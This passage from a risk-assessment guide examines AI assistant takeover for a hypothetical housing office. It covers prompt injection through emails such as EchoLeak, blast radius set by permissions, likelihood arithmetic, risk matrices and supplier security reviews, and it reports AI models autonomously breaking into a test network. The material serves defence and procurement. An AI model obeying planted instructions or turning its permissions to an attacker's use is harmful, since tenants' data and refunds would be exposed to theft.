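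The attack had strict limits. The researchers needed the classifier's weights to work out the frame, and the new tasks were simple. They also point out that "we do not gain access to the host computer". The reprogrammed classifier performed a new task, but the attack did not let it open files or send messages that it couldn't before.

General-purpose models have made the technique largely unnecessary for this kind of attack. The AI Act describes a general-purpose AI system as one with "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", and anyone who can send it text can ask for one of those purposes in ordinary language, without the weights or a specially calculated frame. The model behind the housing office's assistant can probably also write computer code and translate Portuguese. The supplier's standing instructions and filters restrict it to tenants' emails, and an attacker tries to get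 past them.

Elsayed and colleagues predicted that attackers would steal computing power from public services and turn AI assistants into "spies or spam bots". Symantec's finding resembles the first prediction, and EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot collect confidential data, resembles the second. Neither case involved a calculated frame.

### The argument from permissions

Security specialists call everything an attacker could read, change or affect through a captured system its blast radius. These cases support an argument about what determines it:

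1. In a takeover, the attacker directs what the system does.
2. The attacker can then use whatever the system is able to do and is permitted to do.
3. The intended purpose is a description that the supplier and buyer have agreed on. Writing it down removes no ability and cancels no permission.
4. Systems often have abilities or permissions that could do serious harm, whatever their purpose.
5. A modest purpose therefore does not show that a takeover would do little harm.

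The third premise is the easiest to forget, because a system's purpose does guide honest staff. A caseworker who knows the assistant is for tenants' emails won't use it to look up a neighbour. The fourth premise is a claim about how organisations behave, so it needs checking for each system. Three invented examples test the argument.

Suppose the housing office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours and repairs. It has no tools and cannot see any tenant's records. An attacker who controlled it could give visitors a false account number for paying rent, or ask for their dates of birth and collect the answers if there were a way to retrieve them. The attacker might also use the model for other work. The harm is limited to visitors who believe the chatbot and to the cost of the computing. It is limited because the chatbot has no access to anything, not because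 its purpose is modest.

Now suppose the supplier lets the same chatbot send email, so that visitors can have a copy of their answer. An attacker could now send a false rent demand from the office's own address to any tenant whose email address they had. If the supplier had connected the whole mailbox, because that was easier than setting up a send-only account, the attacker could also read tenants' messages, request password resets for other services registered to that mailbox, and use the links that arrived. The chatbot's purpose is still to answer questions about opening hours and repairs, but its blast radius is much larger.

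The third system is a camera at the entrance to a medicine store, with a classifier that decides whether the person outside is on the staff. It answers only yes or no, and a yes opens the lock. An attacker would gain nothing by reprogramming it to count squares, but could get to the medicines by making it answer yes on demand. The classifier has almost no abilities and no account on any computer, so an assessor who listed its logins and tools would find nothing to worry about. The second premise therefore has to include what other equipment or people will do in response to a system's output. The same correction applies to the chatbot without tools, because its main power is that visitors believe it.

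The blast radius of the housing office's assistant is everything its permissions cover, from the case files to the refund records, and anything caseworkers do because they trust its drafts. None of this is apparent from the assistant's stated purpose, but someone who knew its permissions could list it in a few minutes.

### Whether the purpose limits the permissions

A data protection officer might object that the argument separates a system's purpose from its permissions, which organisations are supposed to keep aligned. European data protection law includes the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise these and related duties as requiring organisations to use personal data in ways that fit the context in which they collected it and that people would reasonably expect. Security guidance likewise recommends giving a system only the permissions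 its function needs. An office that followed these rules would never have connected its opening-hours chatbot to the whole mailbox. On this view, a modest purpose is good evidence of modest permissions, and so of a small blast radius.

The objection is right about well-run organisations. An assessor who knew only the purposes of two systems would be right to worry more about the one that approves payments than about the one that gives opening hours. The assessor can also judge a system's permissions against its purpose, because the buyer can remove any permission that the purpose doesn't require, and the service will be unaffected.

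But a system's purpose protects people only once someone has turned it into limits on accounts and tools, and those limits are easy to check directly. Setting them is also harder for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that data protection assessments assume a fairly stable set of uses, whereas it is difficult to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or why. An organisation that cannot say what access its agent will need tends to give it too much.

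Removing every unnecessary permission would still leave some dangerous ones, because some modest purposes require them. A vacuum that steers by camera needs the camera. The housing office's assistant must be able to change refund details to keep them up to date, and that is the permission a thief wants most. Unless the office narrows that permission or has a caseworker approve each change, it has to accept that a successful attacker could redirect tenants' refunds.

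## Estimating how likely and how harmful a takeover is

Before the housing office accepts a dangerous permission, such as the power to change tenants' bank accounts, it needs a rough idea of how often somebody will abuse it and how much that would cost. Writing "very unlikely" in a list of risks is too vague, because it could mean per email, per year or over the life of the contract, and the likelihood can differ by a factor of a hundred between them.

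### Three parts of the likelihood

For a takeover to do harm, someone has to try, an attempt has to succeed, and the harm has to happen before anybody stops it. Assessors should estimate each of these separately, because they depend on different people.

The number of attempts depends on the attackers. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), advises Irish public bodies to understand attackers' motives and capabilities. It distinguishes well-funded, state-aligned groups from criminals and activists, and also includes insiders. The housing office would mainly attract thieves. It might also receive untargeted attacks, because sending an email to ten thousand organisations takes little more effort than sending it to one.

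The share of takeover attempts that succeed depends mostly on the supplier and the model. Measured attack success rates are useful evidence, but only for the kinds of attack that testers tried.

Whether a takeover causes harm depends largely on the buyer, which sets the permissions and watches the results. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the 602 breached organisations in an IBM study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. The housing office would probably notice missing refunds much sooner, because tenants would complain, but possibly nobody would ever notice that a stranger had copied the case files. Quick detection also helps only if the harm takes time, and the thief who used Drift's access to Cloudflare's support cases copied them in about three minutes.

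Suppose an organisation faces *n* attempts in a year, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and a success leads to harm with probability *h*. The chance of harm at least once that year is

1 − (1 − *s* × *h*)^*n*

The formula treats the attempts as independent, like throws of a die.

### The government toolkit's scale

Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, teams score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores to get a result between 1 and 25. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the toolkit's measures of impact.

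| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely: 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3 | Possible: 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | Likely: 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Almost certain: over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 |

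Other measures include hours of downtime, staff turnover and complaints. For effects that are hard to count, such as a loss of public trust, the team consults experts and the people concerned, then agrees on a score. If one event could have several outcomes, the team can weight them or use the highest impact score. It then compares the risk with the organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of that kind of risk its leaders have agreed to accept.

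The likelihood table gives percentages but no time period. This matters for takeover because attackers can keep trying for as long as the system is in use. A risk that belongs in band 2 over one month can belong in band 5 over a three-year contract. Teams should write a period next to every likelihood and use the same one throughout the register. A year is a sensible choice, since most budgets are annual.

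### The housing office's score

The numbers in this example are invented. At the end of each quarter, the housing office pays refunds averaging £600 to 2,000 tenants. An attacker who took control of the assistant just before a payment date could redirect the whole £1.2 million. The office expects 200 attempts a year by email, and the supplier's tests suggest that 0.5% of attempts succeed. No caseworker approves changes of bank account, so the office assumes that every successful attempt leads to a loss and sets *h* to 1.

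1. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995.
2. All 200 attempts fail with probability 0.995^200, which is about 37%.
3. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.995^200, which is about 63%. This is band 4.
4. A loss of £1.2 million is impact 5, so the score is 4 × 5 = 20.

An assessor who mistook the supplier's 0.5% for the yearly risk would put the likelihood in band 1 and get a score of 5. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are percentages and a supplier has no reason to mention in its test report how many emails the office receives.

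Now suppose a caseworker has to approve every change. An attacker who controls the assistant might still get 40 false changes past busy staff before somebody notices the pattern, and those changes would cost £24,000. The approval requirement therefore lowers the impact to 2 and the score to 8.

| Assessment | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% mistaken for the yearly risk | 1 | 5 | 5 |
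| Repeated attempts counted, no approval | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Repeated attempts counted, caseworkers approve changes | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The score of 8 depends on several assumptions that the office should record. If caseworkers caught nine out of ten takeovers before any money moved, *h* would be 0.1 and the yearly chance of a loss would be about 9.5%, which is in band 2, so the score would be 4. The score of 8 also assumes that the office repays the tenants. If the tenants had to bear the £24,000 themselves, it would be a cost to citizens, which the toolkit rates at level 4, and the score would be 16. The toolkit also rates more than 24 hours of operational downtime as catastrophic, so if the office switched off its assistant for two days after an attack, the score could return to 20 unless caseworkers could answer the emails themselves.

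The number of attempts has a large effect on the risk band, and it is the input the office knows least about. At a success rate of 0.5%, ten attempts a year keep the risk in band 1, while 45 raise it to band 3, 139 to band 4 and 322 to band 5. A supplier that serves many customers and logs suspicious emails could estimate the number of attempts far better than the office can.

### Attempts that depend on one another

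Attempts on the office's assistant aren't independent, because a flaw in the assistant affects all of them. Suppose one assistant in ten has a flaw that lets 5% of attacks through, and the other nine let none through. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but if the assistant is flawed, at least one of the year's 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed. An office that doesn't know which kind it has therefore faces a yearly risk of about 10%, not the 63% it would face if attempts were independent.

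In general, if an assistant's success rate is fixed but uncertain, using the average rate in the formula gives the highest possible answer, and any real variation between assistants makes the true answer lower. The results of repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts raise the risk instead. If each of the first 100 attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, and attackers then find an approach that works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts rises to about 92%, which is band 5. An attacker may also have practised elsewhere, in which case the 2% rate applies from the first email.

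The two effects change the estimate in opposite directions, and the office can't assume that they cancel out. The 63% is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but an assessor shouldn't claim that it is accurate to the percentage point. It is still much closer to the truth than 0.5%, unless somebody has good evidence that the assistant resists nearly every kind of attack.

### One failure that reaches every customer

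The calculation so far covers only emails to one office. Suppose the supplier has 500 customers and also has a 2% chance each year of losing the credentials that open their refund records. An average of ten customers a year would be harmed, but the harm would fall on all 500 at once in about one year out of 50.

For a single office, the chance is 2% either way, but the harm is worse when all the supplier's customers are hit at once. The supplier's staff would have 500 customers to help, and other services in the same city might rely on the same company. NCSC-IE warns that an attack on one provider of live data to AI systems could disrupt several public services at once. The office's own score wouldn't reflect this, because a 2% chance is band 1 and the product of likelihood and harm can't exceed 5, however many other offices fail on the same day.

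Someone who oversees many buyers has to add up their exposure. The toolkit encourages government departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service. If the log recorded each system's supplier and sub-suppliers, it could show that forty departments had separately logged the same band 1 risk.

The share of breaches involving third parties has risen sharply. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches it studied. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that the figure was 30% in the previous year's edition, already double that of the edition before, and that Verizon uses Salesloft Drift as an example.

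The 48% figure is the share of breaches that involved a third party. It leaves out organisations that had no breach, so it would be a mistake to enter it as the likelihood that a supplier will suffer one. If 10% of comparable offices had a breach each year (another invented figure), about 5% would have one that involved a third party.

The category is also broad. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists the three kinds of event it covers:

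- **A flaw in a supplier's product** lets an attacker into the customer's own systems.
- **A supplier that stores the customer's data** loses it.
- **A supplier with a connection to the customer's systems** gives an attacker a way in.

The housing office is exposed to the second and third of these, through the case files its supplier may hold and the credentials that open the refund records. According to TechTarget, many of the incidents resulted from weak login checks, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. Customers control some of these weaknesses.

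### Why past frequency is a weak guide

The usual way to estimate an event's likelihood is to count how often it has happened before. The toolkit recommends this where possible but notes that AI is too new to provide much history. It suggests combining the available records with model tests, expert judgement and monitored trials.

IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of the organisations in its yearly study had suffered a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. The previous year's figure was 13%, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more*. The study included only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary organisation will suffer a breach that targets its AI. The rise could partly reflect more organisations having AI systems to attack.

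The study's loss figures are also hard to apply to other organisations. IBM puts the average loss from incidents involving prompt injection at $5.89 million. The housing office, which stands to lose £1.2 million in refunds, should not adopt an average from a study whose participants lost between 2,590 and 115,380 records each. Organisations also differ in their safeguards. Security Management reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI, while 40% of organisations in the study used such controls. The two questions differ, but the gap suggests that breaches are more common among organisations without controls.

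Records also go out of date quickly, as reports about the UK in autumn 2026 show. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the UK's NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had still not seen attackers exploiting flaws at the rate they were being found (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

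These statements don't quite contradict each other, because attackers could use AI more often without exploiting more flaws overall. Still, an assessor who looked in October at past attacks would have found little sign of a change already under way. The NCSC also said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so an office that had dealt with those would be less affected than the headlines suggest.

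Verizon reports that attackers use AI to exploit known software flaws within hours, where they used to take months. Meanwhile, TechTarget reports that defenders' median time to repair the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's data ends in November 2025, before the latest models came out, so the gap between attackers' and defenders' speed may well be wider now.

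### What an AI-run attack on a network costs

The price of an attack affects how many attackers will try it. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest test of AI hacking, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger defences than earlier tests and, unlike them, no weakness planted for the models to find.

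Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

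The test conditions favoured the models. The Institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test involved breaking into a network, not misleading an AI assistant by email, so for the housing office it is relevant to how safe its supplier's computers and credentials are.

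The price of an attack stays low even after a large allowance for these conditions. Suppose a real network with an alert security team would stop 99 out of 100 such attacks, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one. An attacker would then spend about $16,800 on computing for each break-in, and one break-in at a supplier might give access to hundreds of customers' accounts. The attacker would still need a capable model that doesn't refuse. The NCSC says in Martin's report that attackers already use cheap open models and resellers that sell illegal access, although the attack tools it described in November gave them no new abilities.

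The NCSC's response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. A buyer can therefore keep its list of what an attacker might want from its assistant, but should expect more attempts and revise its estimates of how often they will succeed. OpenAI's models went from failing every run on the same network to succeeding in every completed run, so a clean test result from last year is weak evidence that a supplier's system can withstand current attackers.

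### What the scores conceal

The toolkit's method is a version of a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into priorities. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found several faults, some of which the toolkit's scale shares.

Very different risks can receive the same score. A 51% chance of losing £1.1 million and a 79% chance of losing £50 million both score 20. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

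A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the housing office has a 55% chance of losing £60,000 this year because the assistant mistypes account numbers. This scores 4 × 3 = 12, and the average loss is 55% of £60,000, or £33,000. A takeover with a 4% chance of costing £1.2 million scores only 1 × 5 = 5, although its average loss is £48,000. Cox showed that when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Takeover is likely to be one of the rare, severe risks for many offices.

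The scores also mislead about safeguards, because each step on the toolkit's impact scale multiplies the money by four or five but adds only one to the score. Approval by caseworkers cut the housing office's score from 20 to 8, so it appears to remove 60% of the risk, but it cut the loss by 98%, from £1.2 million to £24,000. A manager who compared safeguards by the points they removed could easily buy the wrong one.

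Cox also points out that two people can rate the same risk differently, since each must judge which category an uncertain consequence belongs in. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and argues for replacing ranks with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions.

Talbot (2018) accepts many of the limitations of matrices but defends them, saying that they promote discussion, bring some consistency and keep a workshop on track, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, Talbot argues that they study the matrix apart from the information people put into it, and so don't show how it performs in practice. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, which is a milder conclusion than some readers suppose.

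Talbot is right that a good team won't follow a score blindly. But even in a friendly workshop, the team would miss the housing office's error with the 0.5% if nobody asked what the percentage measured, and the matrix doesn't prompt that question. Wolters Kluwer, a company that publishes guidance on risk, suggests that the team would do better to map out how an accident could happen and check that the most important safeguards are reliable than to debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

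### Ranges and loss models

Instead of choosing one number for each input, the housing office could choose three. The table uses the same formula as before.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that harm follows a success | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of harm in the year | 1% | 63% | Over 99% |

The answers run from band 1 to band 5. This range reflects what the office knows, and a single score of 20 would have hidden it. The office may still have enough information to decide. Suppose that having caseworkers approve changes costs £40,000 a year in staff time and saves £1,176,000 if an attacker succeeds. Approval pays for itself if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 3.4%. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, seven attempts a year are enough to reach that level. The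 office can therefore decide whether it is confident enough in the low case to go without approval, without settling whether the risk is 40% or 80%. This calculation leaves out the distress of tenants who can't pay for food, which strengthens the case for approval.

A quantified loss model takes the same idea further:

1. The team gives a range for each input, including the size of the loss, and says which values in the range are more likely.
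2. A computer picks a value for each input and simulates one year.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. The team reads off the results, for example the chance of losing more than £200,000 in a year.

Such a model can properly account for a supplier's failure by simulating it once and applying it to every customer. It can also show which guess affects the result most. For the housing office, that would probably be the number of attempted attacks, so the office might learn more by asking its supplier for attack logs than by commissioning another test of the AI model.

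The inputs are still guesses, and a chart of ten thousand simulated years can make them look like measurements, particularly if senior managers see the results without the ranges behind them. But a score of 4 rests on the same guesses and reveals less about them. The toolkit asks teams to combine qualitative and quantitative methods, so they can use both a score and a simulation. A small office could enter the toolkit's score in its register and write the period, the three inputs and the break-even point next to it, which takes an afternoon and no special software.

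All of these estimates will go out of date. The toolkit suggests reassessing a risk when the underlying model changes, which would catch changes in the share of attempts that succeed. But the number of attempts can change while the housing office's system stays the same, as may have happened in autumn 2026, so the office should also revisit its figures when a national agency reports a change in attackers' behaviour.

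## What supplier security reviews ask and what their evidence shows

The housing office can only guess how many people will try to take over its assistant, but its supplier may have logs of past attempts. The supplier also knows how often test attacks succeeded, who can change the assistant's standing instructions and where the office's credentials are kept. The supplier security review is the office's main chance to get this information before it signs a contract. Like most buyers, the office would probably start with a list of questions written by someone else.

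### Six sets of questions

To cover the takeover of an AI system, a supplier security review has to show the buyer how an attacker could direct the system and what the system could then do. Six published sets of review questions elicit only part of this information.

The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, published in July 2026, is the easiest to use. Its 46 questions cover nine topics, including data, testing, human oversight and the end of the contract. Some of the answers would help during an attack, such as whether the buyer can pause or switch off the system. But none of the questions mentions an attacker, and the only one about misuse is about how the supplier helps users avoid it. The housing office could get good answers to all 46 questions and still not learn that a stranger's email might change a tenant's bank account.

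The security questions in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* are for the buyer's own project team. They cover new ways to attack the organisation, who the "new threat actors" are, and whether outside components could introduce weaknesses. The team must also consider whether the system interacts with a business-critical function. The team could mention refunds in that answer, but no question prompts it to work out what an attacker could do with them. For many questions, the team can reuse answers from an existing cyber assessment if it has expanded them to cover AI, though a busy team might skip that step.

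The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* lists nine supplier assurances for police forces in England and Wales, adapted from a questionnaire used by the Norfolk and Suffolk forces. They include encryption, penetration testing, version control, real-time monitoring and the separation of one customer's data from another's. One covers controls that keep police data off the open internet, which is relevant to attacks like EchoLeak. The College presents the list as a starting point and tells forces to add questions from their own risk assessment.

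California's state bodies must complete a form whenever they buy or renew generative AI. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) would rate the housing office's assistant as high risk because it handles personal and financial information. Officials record how much harm would follow if someone disclosed or altered the system's information without authority, which covers part of what an attacker could do. They must also submit a new form if they switch on more AI features. That rule would have required a new form for the housing office's bank-account update, which arrived after the first assessment.

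The same form has a box to tick if the system "will not spoof or engage in fraud". A supplier could honestly tick it for a system that has never deceived anyone, but the tick would not show what the system would do under an attacker's direction. The form's sample safeguards do mention that attackers may target AI systems to steal or manipulate information, and they recommend firewalls, intrusion detection, regular checks for weaknesses and limits on the flow of sensitive data. Only the last of these would do much against a malicious email that the assistant is supposed to read.

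The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which suppliers complete about themselves. One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and suppliers have space to justify their answers. The questionnaire accompanies a set of controls with 247 objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) includes adversarial attacks among the risks to assess and recommends adversarial testing where it applies. But a supplier that fills in one form for all its customers cannot describe what an attacker could do at the housing office, because the office chooses the permissions.

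Powell and Oswald designed a "system card" that supplier and customer complete together. Its security section includes reports from red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and details of the remaining security risks. Another section covers how closely the system connects to the customer's existing technology. A diligent team could work out most of what it needs to know about takeover from these entries. But the card was a proposal for national security bodies. A government expert also told Powell and Oswald that companies "might be missing" security in their testing.

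| Question set | Who answers | How an attacker could direct the system | What the system could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions to ask AI suppliers* | Supplier | Not covered | Not covered, though it includes switching the system off |
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Buyer's project team | New kinds of attack and attacker | Only whether the system interacts with a critical function |
| College of Policing | Supplier | Penetration tests, but nothing on planted instructions | Only data reaching the open internet |
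| California Department of Technology | Buyer's chief information officer | Sample safeguards, but no direct question | Harm from disclosed, altered or unavailable information |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Supplier | Security controls, with adversarial testing in the guidance | Depends on permissions that the supplier's form can't describe |
| Powell and Oswald | Supplier and buyer together | Reports of attack tests | Remaining risks and connections, but no list of possible actions |

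None of the six requires anyone to list the actions an attacker could take through the system, likely in part because much of this material treats an AI system as a supplier's storage for the buyer's data. Encryption and storage location are sensible concerns for stored data, but they matter less when the system can take actions.

Even a better list would have limits. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger, who developed a question-based guide to buying secure AI, state that it serves only to sort the products on offer and cannot establish that a system is safe. Buyers can use it to find out whether a supplier has thought about basic security and whether anyone there can answer the questions properly. Ruling out suppliers that fail on either point saves the buyer a lot of time.

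### What each kind of evidence can show

A supplier's own answers are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to embellish. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) reports interviews with university staff who buy educational technology, often using a standard questionnaire. One participant complained that suppliers sometimes answer "in very ambiguous ways", and another thought the assessment probably had limited value. An answer is more useful if the buyer can check it. The housing office can test "the assistant cannot send email" in a few minutes, but would find it hard to disprove "We follow the principle of least privilege".

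Certificates and audit reports come from somebody outside the supplier. Buyers of AI systems will mostly meet three kinds:

- **SOC 2** is an auditor's report on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.
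- **ISO/IEC 27001** certification confirms that an organisation has a system for managing information security, with policies, risk assessments and regular reviews.
- **ISO/IEC 42001** certification confirms the same sort of thing for how an organisation manages AI.

University staff in *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* had more confidence in SOC 2 than in questionnaires, reasonably, since an auditor has looked at evidence. But all three documents are about how a company runs itself, so a company could hold all of them and still sell an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions in one of every ten planted emails.

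The buyer also needs to check what a certificate covers. The California Department of Technology warns of suppliers that claim SOC 2 compliance but present their hosting company's certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance tells customers to obtain the audit report itself and look for gaps that affect their own use. For the housing office, a report that covered the supplier's cloud servers but left out the store of customers' credentials would have an important gap.

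Smaller suppliers may have no audit report. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of Danish software companies, participants described audits as costly, and customers used a questionnaire when a supplier could not provide an audit report. A buyer that rejected every uncertified company would lose some careful small ones, so it would do better to examine other evidence.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the supplier's computers or software and report what they find. Such a test might have revealed an exposed server like those in the ShadowRay campaign, or a token with too many permissions. It provides little evidence about planted instructions unless the testers were asked to try them. Kieseberg and colleagues found that the usual methods run into problems specific to many modern AI techniques, and that AI is harder to test than conventional software even when testers have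 the model and its training data. The buyer should therefore read the part of the report that defines what the testers were allowed to attack, and check its date.

Attack tests on the AI itself are the most direct evidence of whether it resists planted instructions. A useful report gives the number of attempts and whether the attackers could adapt. It covers both the model and the product the buyer will receive, including its tools. However good the results, these tests don't measure the risk from stolen tokens.

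A component list names the software, models and outside companies that a product depends on, ideally with version numbers. When attackers published the malicious LiteLLM release, a supplier with such a list could have told its customers within minutes whether it had installed that version. The list does not show that a component is safe, because a model with a backdoor has the same name and version as a clean one. The list also goes out of date quickly, as Salesloft's list of sub-suppliers did, so a buyer needs a way to get updates.

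The last kind of evidence is the supplier's incident history. A good incident report shows how the supplier found the problem, how long that took and what it changed afterwards. The repeated unauthorised changes to Grok are better evidence of how well xAI controls changes than a written policy would be. A clean history is harder to interpret, because the supplier may have had no incidents or may have noticed none. Uber's alerts, for instance, did not go off when an attacker used a sub-supplier's valid credentials. A buyer who simply prefers suppliers with no reported incidents will therefore favour some that are poor at detecting them.

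### Whether questionnaire answers predict breaches

The best data on questionnaires come from insurance. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, has organisations answer hundreds of questions about their security. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, its analysts matched the answers to a year of insurance claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question, they calculated

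signal strength = (share with an incident among those answering no) / (share with an incident among those answering yes)

A value of 1 means the answer has no connection with incidents. The highest value, 5.58, was for a question about "hardening", which here means using software to enforce secure settings across an organisation's computers. Managing who has administrator rights on individual computers scored 2.92, and fixing serious flaws within seven days scored 2.19.

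These ratios show that some answers are informative, but a buyer will seldom receive those answers. For example, 96% of organisations answered yes to the hardening question. Across all industries, 9.6% of organisations had an incident. If that rate applies to the organisations that answered the hardening question, about 45% of those answering no had an incident, compared with about 8% of those answering yes. A no should therefore alarm the buyer, but a yes lowers the estimated chance of an incident only from 9.6% to 8.1%.

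A yes to the question about seven-day repairs is more informative, because only 24% answered yes. The same calculation gives an incident rate of about 5% for them and 11% for the rest. A yes to a demanding question can halve the estimated risk, which a yes to an easy question hardly changes.

A single yes to a question about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, can be misleading. Marsh McLennan examined three such questions, whose individual values were 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. Organisations that answered yes to either of the last two therefore had slightly more incidents than those that answered no. Organisations that answered yes to all three did better, with a combined value of 1.44. Partial protection leaves some routes into a system open, and a short questionnaire may cover only one of the routes.

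Marsh's 2025 update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, supports this. It found that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with software that detects attacks was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the study covered thousands of organisations, and that multi-factor authentication had become almost universal, so it distinguished good security from bad less well than before. Asking suppliers how many of their computers have a control is therefore more useful than asking whether they have it at all.

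These findings are correlations, and in the 2023 study the analysts looked at each control separately. An organisation that enforces secure settings probably does many other things well. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance and security advice, so it gains if clients believe the controls matter. The answers came from organisations that wanted insurance and could have trouble claiming if they lied, whereas a supplier trying to win a contract may have more to gain from exaggerating.

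There is much less evidence on whether supplier reviews are useful. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) reports a survey in which organisations that had suffered a breach gave supplier assessments a slightly higher priority than those that had not, though the correlation between an assessment's rank and a breach was weak (−0.15). It interprets this as a sign that the assessments may be effective, but acknowledges that organisations may simply take suppliers more seriously after a breach.

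### Whether security ratings do better

A security rating avoids flattering answers because a rating company measures the supplier from outside. The company looks for signs such as infected computers and outdated software, and combines them into a score. *Risky Business* (2019) developed such a method to address the limits of questionnaires and audits, and found that the importance of each sign varied with the type of organisation. The paper also describes how thieves used a supplier's stolen credentials to enter the retailer Target's network and expose the card details of about 40 million customers.

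The most detailed test is *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021). It compared 257 American hospitals that had reported a breach with 331 similar hospitals that had not, using 3,528 yearly observations from 2014 to 2019. The ratings came from the company BitSight, whose scale runs from 250 to 900. Each additional point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach. If that holds across the scale, a hospital rated 100 points higher would have about 45% lower odds.

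The relationship is real, but it is hard to use for judging a single supplier. The model estimated that a hospital rated 400 had a 38% chance of a breach in a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 74%. For ratings of 450 or more, the interval included zero. The average hospital scored about 630, so the model is of little use for estimating a typical hospital's risk. The percentages probably also overstate the risk, because Choi and Johnson deliberately chose a sample in which nearly half the hospitals had suffered a breach.

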